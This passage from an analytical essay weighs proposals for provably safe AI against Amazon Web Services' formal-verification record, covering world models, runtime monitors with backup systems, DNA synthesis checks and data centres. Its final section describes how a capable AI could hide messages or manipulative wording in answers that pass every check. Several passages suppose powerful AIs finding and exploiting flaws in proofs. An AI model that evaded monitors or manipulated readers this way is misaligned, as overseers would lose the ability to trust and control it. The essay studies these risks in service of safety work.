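metres away. If nobody in the house moves faster than 2 metres per second, that is 1.5 metres. But a running child may do 4 metres per second, which requires 2.5 metres. To cover every human being, including Olympic sprinters, v would have to be about 13, and the robot would stop whenever anyone came within 7 metres. It would then be safe and of no use in a kitchen. The designer will probably choose a lower speed, and δ then includes the chance that a child runs.

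Hatfield-Dodds thinks this dilemma will defeat the whole approach. Replying to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that sound models can also be informative enough to be useful. That is too sweeping, since the robot with a 2.5-metre limit might be useful in a warehouse. But Ammann's own example doesn't refute him. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat, and the robot could beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody has proved a limit on the error of those springs. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can be good enough to win at table tennis, where a missed ball only loses a point, but not that a sound model can be useful.

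Her second line of defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If a sensor reading contradicts the model, a simpler backup system takes over. In one version of this design, the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. Suppose the data centre's backup fans can always prevent overheating if they start while the temperature is below 45 degrees. The AI may then do anything that provably keeps the temperature below 45 for the next two steps, and the backup takes over when no such proof is available.

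Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can reveal that the model has failed. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but is mistaken that a real guarantee would make it pointless. AWS combined proof with monitoring when it ran its proved authorization engine alongside the old one for a year. However, the monitor has to detect the failure in time, and the backup has to be safe in a situation that the engineers didn't foresee. During the DynamoDB outage, an automatic failover removed working load balancers because it relied on health checks that were themselves failing.

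Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. AWS's experience supports this, since writing down its access rules exposed disagreements about what the rules meant. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker because a safety model has to be right about every plan that might work, while an attacker's model has to be right about only one that does.

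### Whether stronger attackers make proof necessary

In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro writes that a complex system without a proof is very likely to have flaws, and that powerful AIs will find and exploit them. On this view, nothing weaker than proof will withstand such attackers, however hard proof may be. He thinks critics have the argument backwards, because his case doesn't depend on proof making safety easy.

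His paper with Tegmark tries to derive this from logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

For a program on an idealised computer, the conclusion is correct. In principle, checking every state the program can reach would produce either a proof or a violation. But the axioms for a physical device are a world model, and they may omit the fact that makes the device safe. Suppose a crane carries loads over a path that is closed off by a locked fence, and the axioms omit the fence. There is then no proof that the crane can't drop a load on someone, even though nobody can get onto the path. Conversely, if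 the axioms include the fence but omit a gap in it, there is a proof, but someone may still be hurt.

Omohundro's practical argument is stronger than the logical one. An attacker looks for an input that the tests missed. Proofs that cover all inputs, such as those of AWS's isolation theorems, remove that advantage.

But strong attackers also make a wrong model more dangerous. If a model is wrong only about wear or bad weather, harm follows only in some cases. An attacker looking for the model's errors will try to make sure that harm follows, which raises the real risk towards ε + δ. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people have already hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In one attack, a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program stores there doesn't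 cover this attack.

The argument therefore shows that proof would be very valuable against such attackers, but not that it is available. It is strongest where δ is small, which is mainly in software. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of powerful AI in general when discussing why it matters. Ammann is fairly open about this in her post, saying that the approach suits power grids, supply chains and critical software, and that it would contain a powerful AI without improving its goals.

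### Software and its interfaces

AWS's evidence is directly relevant to the software-only proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI translate programs between languages with a proof that the two versions are equivalent. They also suggest that AI could replace the world's faulty old software with verified versions. AWS did this by hand when it replaced the IAM engine, and Claude has since done something similar for zlib, though without a proof that its version behaves like the original C code. For these proposals, the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

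AWS's experience also shows that access rules are harder to specify than Tegmark and Omohundro claim. They write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But a formal specification has to say which credentials are valid for what, and the IAM team got many details of its access rules wrong at first.

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much more than with specifications and models. So far he has been right, since Claude was much more reliable at proving its repairs to Python programs than at specifying them. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest corrections and find counterexamples while people keep control of the model. AWS's solvers already produce such counterexamples for access policies, but those policies are written in a language far simpler than any that could describe a power grid.

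### Data centres

Another of the paper's examples is an AI that manages a data centre. It would have to allocate computing power according to contracts, obey legal limits on computing power and keep intruders out. The world model would include the isolation of customers from one another, the allocation of resources and secure hardware.

AWS has proved a good part of the first item for the Nitro Isolation Engine, leaving aside timing and hardware faults.

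A program can check a legal limit on computing power by counting processor hours, but the limit has the same weakness as a refund limit that applies to each session. A customer could split a large training run between several accounts or companies, each below the limit, and every data centre could prove that it had complied. Whoever writes the rule would need a way to recognise parts of the same run.

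The behaviour of the whole data centre is harder still. The DynamoDB outage began in software that AWS's engineers hadn't modelled, and they can't yet reliably predict metastable failures. An AI that shifted work between servers could easily set one off.

AWS's evidence supports guarantees about components of a data centre and some of the protocols that connect them, but not about the data centre as a whole. This is a favourable case, because AWS designed much of the equipment, owns the buildings, can measure almost anything inside them and has had formal methods specialists for more than a decade. If nobody has a complete model of even this system, it would be rash to expect one soon for systems that nobody designed.

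### DNA machines and biology

The DNA proposals combine the claim that a synthesis machine makes only the sequences on an approved list with the claim that those sequences are harmless. The two claims need very different evidence.

Hatfield-Dodds attacked the second. He thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines to verify that DNA is safe for people, and said that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what much of the body's RNA does, and the calculation would require quantum chemistry far beyond what is possible today. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed that machines judge safety automatically. A biosafety board would draw up the list, and the machine would only have to enforce it.

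The 2023 paper doesn't quite support him. It says that design software would not produce anything that wasn't "provably safe for humans", and that synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable, but Omohundro's later version is the better proposal. A verified boundary is well suited to checking a sequence against a list, and the program that does it could be as small and as thoroughly proved as an authorization engine. AWS's record supports that part, but not the claim that the machine's valves and chemicals behave as the program specifies, or that nobody can open the case and bypass the check. The board would also have to consider whether someone could order several approved pieces and join them into something dangerous.

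Ammann thinks a proof about biology itself may be possible if it is modest enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells can let the virus in. The model would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells.

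This is a clever way to shrink the problem, and much more realistic than simulating a whole person for years. But the specification in her joint paper covers toxic substances as well as pathogens, and a toxin may cause harm without a virus that enters cells. Each comparison of two proteins would also need a proved limit on its error, since one false negative could let a dangerous virus through. AWS's work gives no evidence about whether anyone will find such limits. Ammann herself says the full system is too hard for current capabilities.

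### People

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They suggest leaving people's choices open and proving that the AI is safe for every behaviour within some set of possible human behaviours.

AWS's proofs already allow for any request or guest program. This works because what they protect is inside the computer, where a person can affect it only through a narrow interface. It doesn't work when the person is the one to protect. People can run at the household robot, climb on it or ask it to do something foolish, and hardly any useful robot is safe in every such case. The designer has to assume that people won't do some of these things, and that assumption has to be checked by observation because it can't be proved.

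Harm through words is even harder to rule out. Critics worry that a very capable AI could hide a message or a manipulative suggestion in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes that the verifier prove that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or none, so it can convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This could work for a task like sorting a list of prices, which has only one correct result. But an e-mail to an upset customer has many acceptable wordings, and the AI could choose one that manipulates the reader. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for this approach and doesn't recommend it for chatbots.
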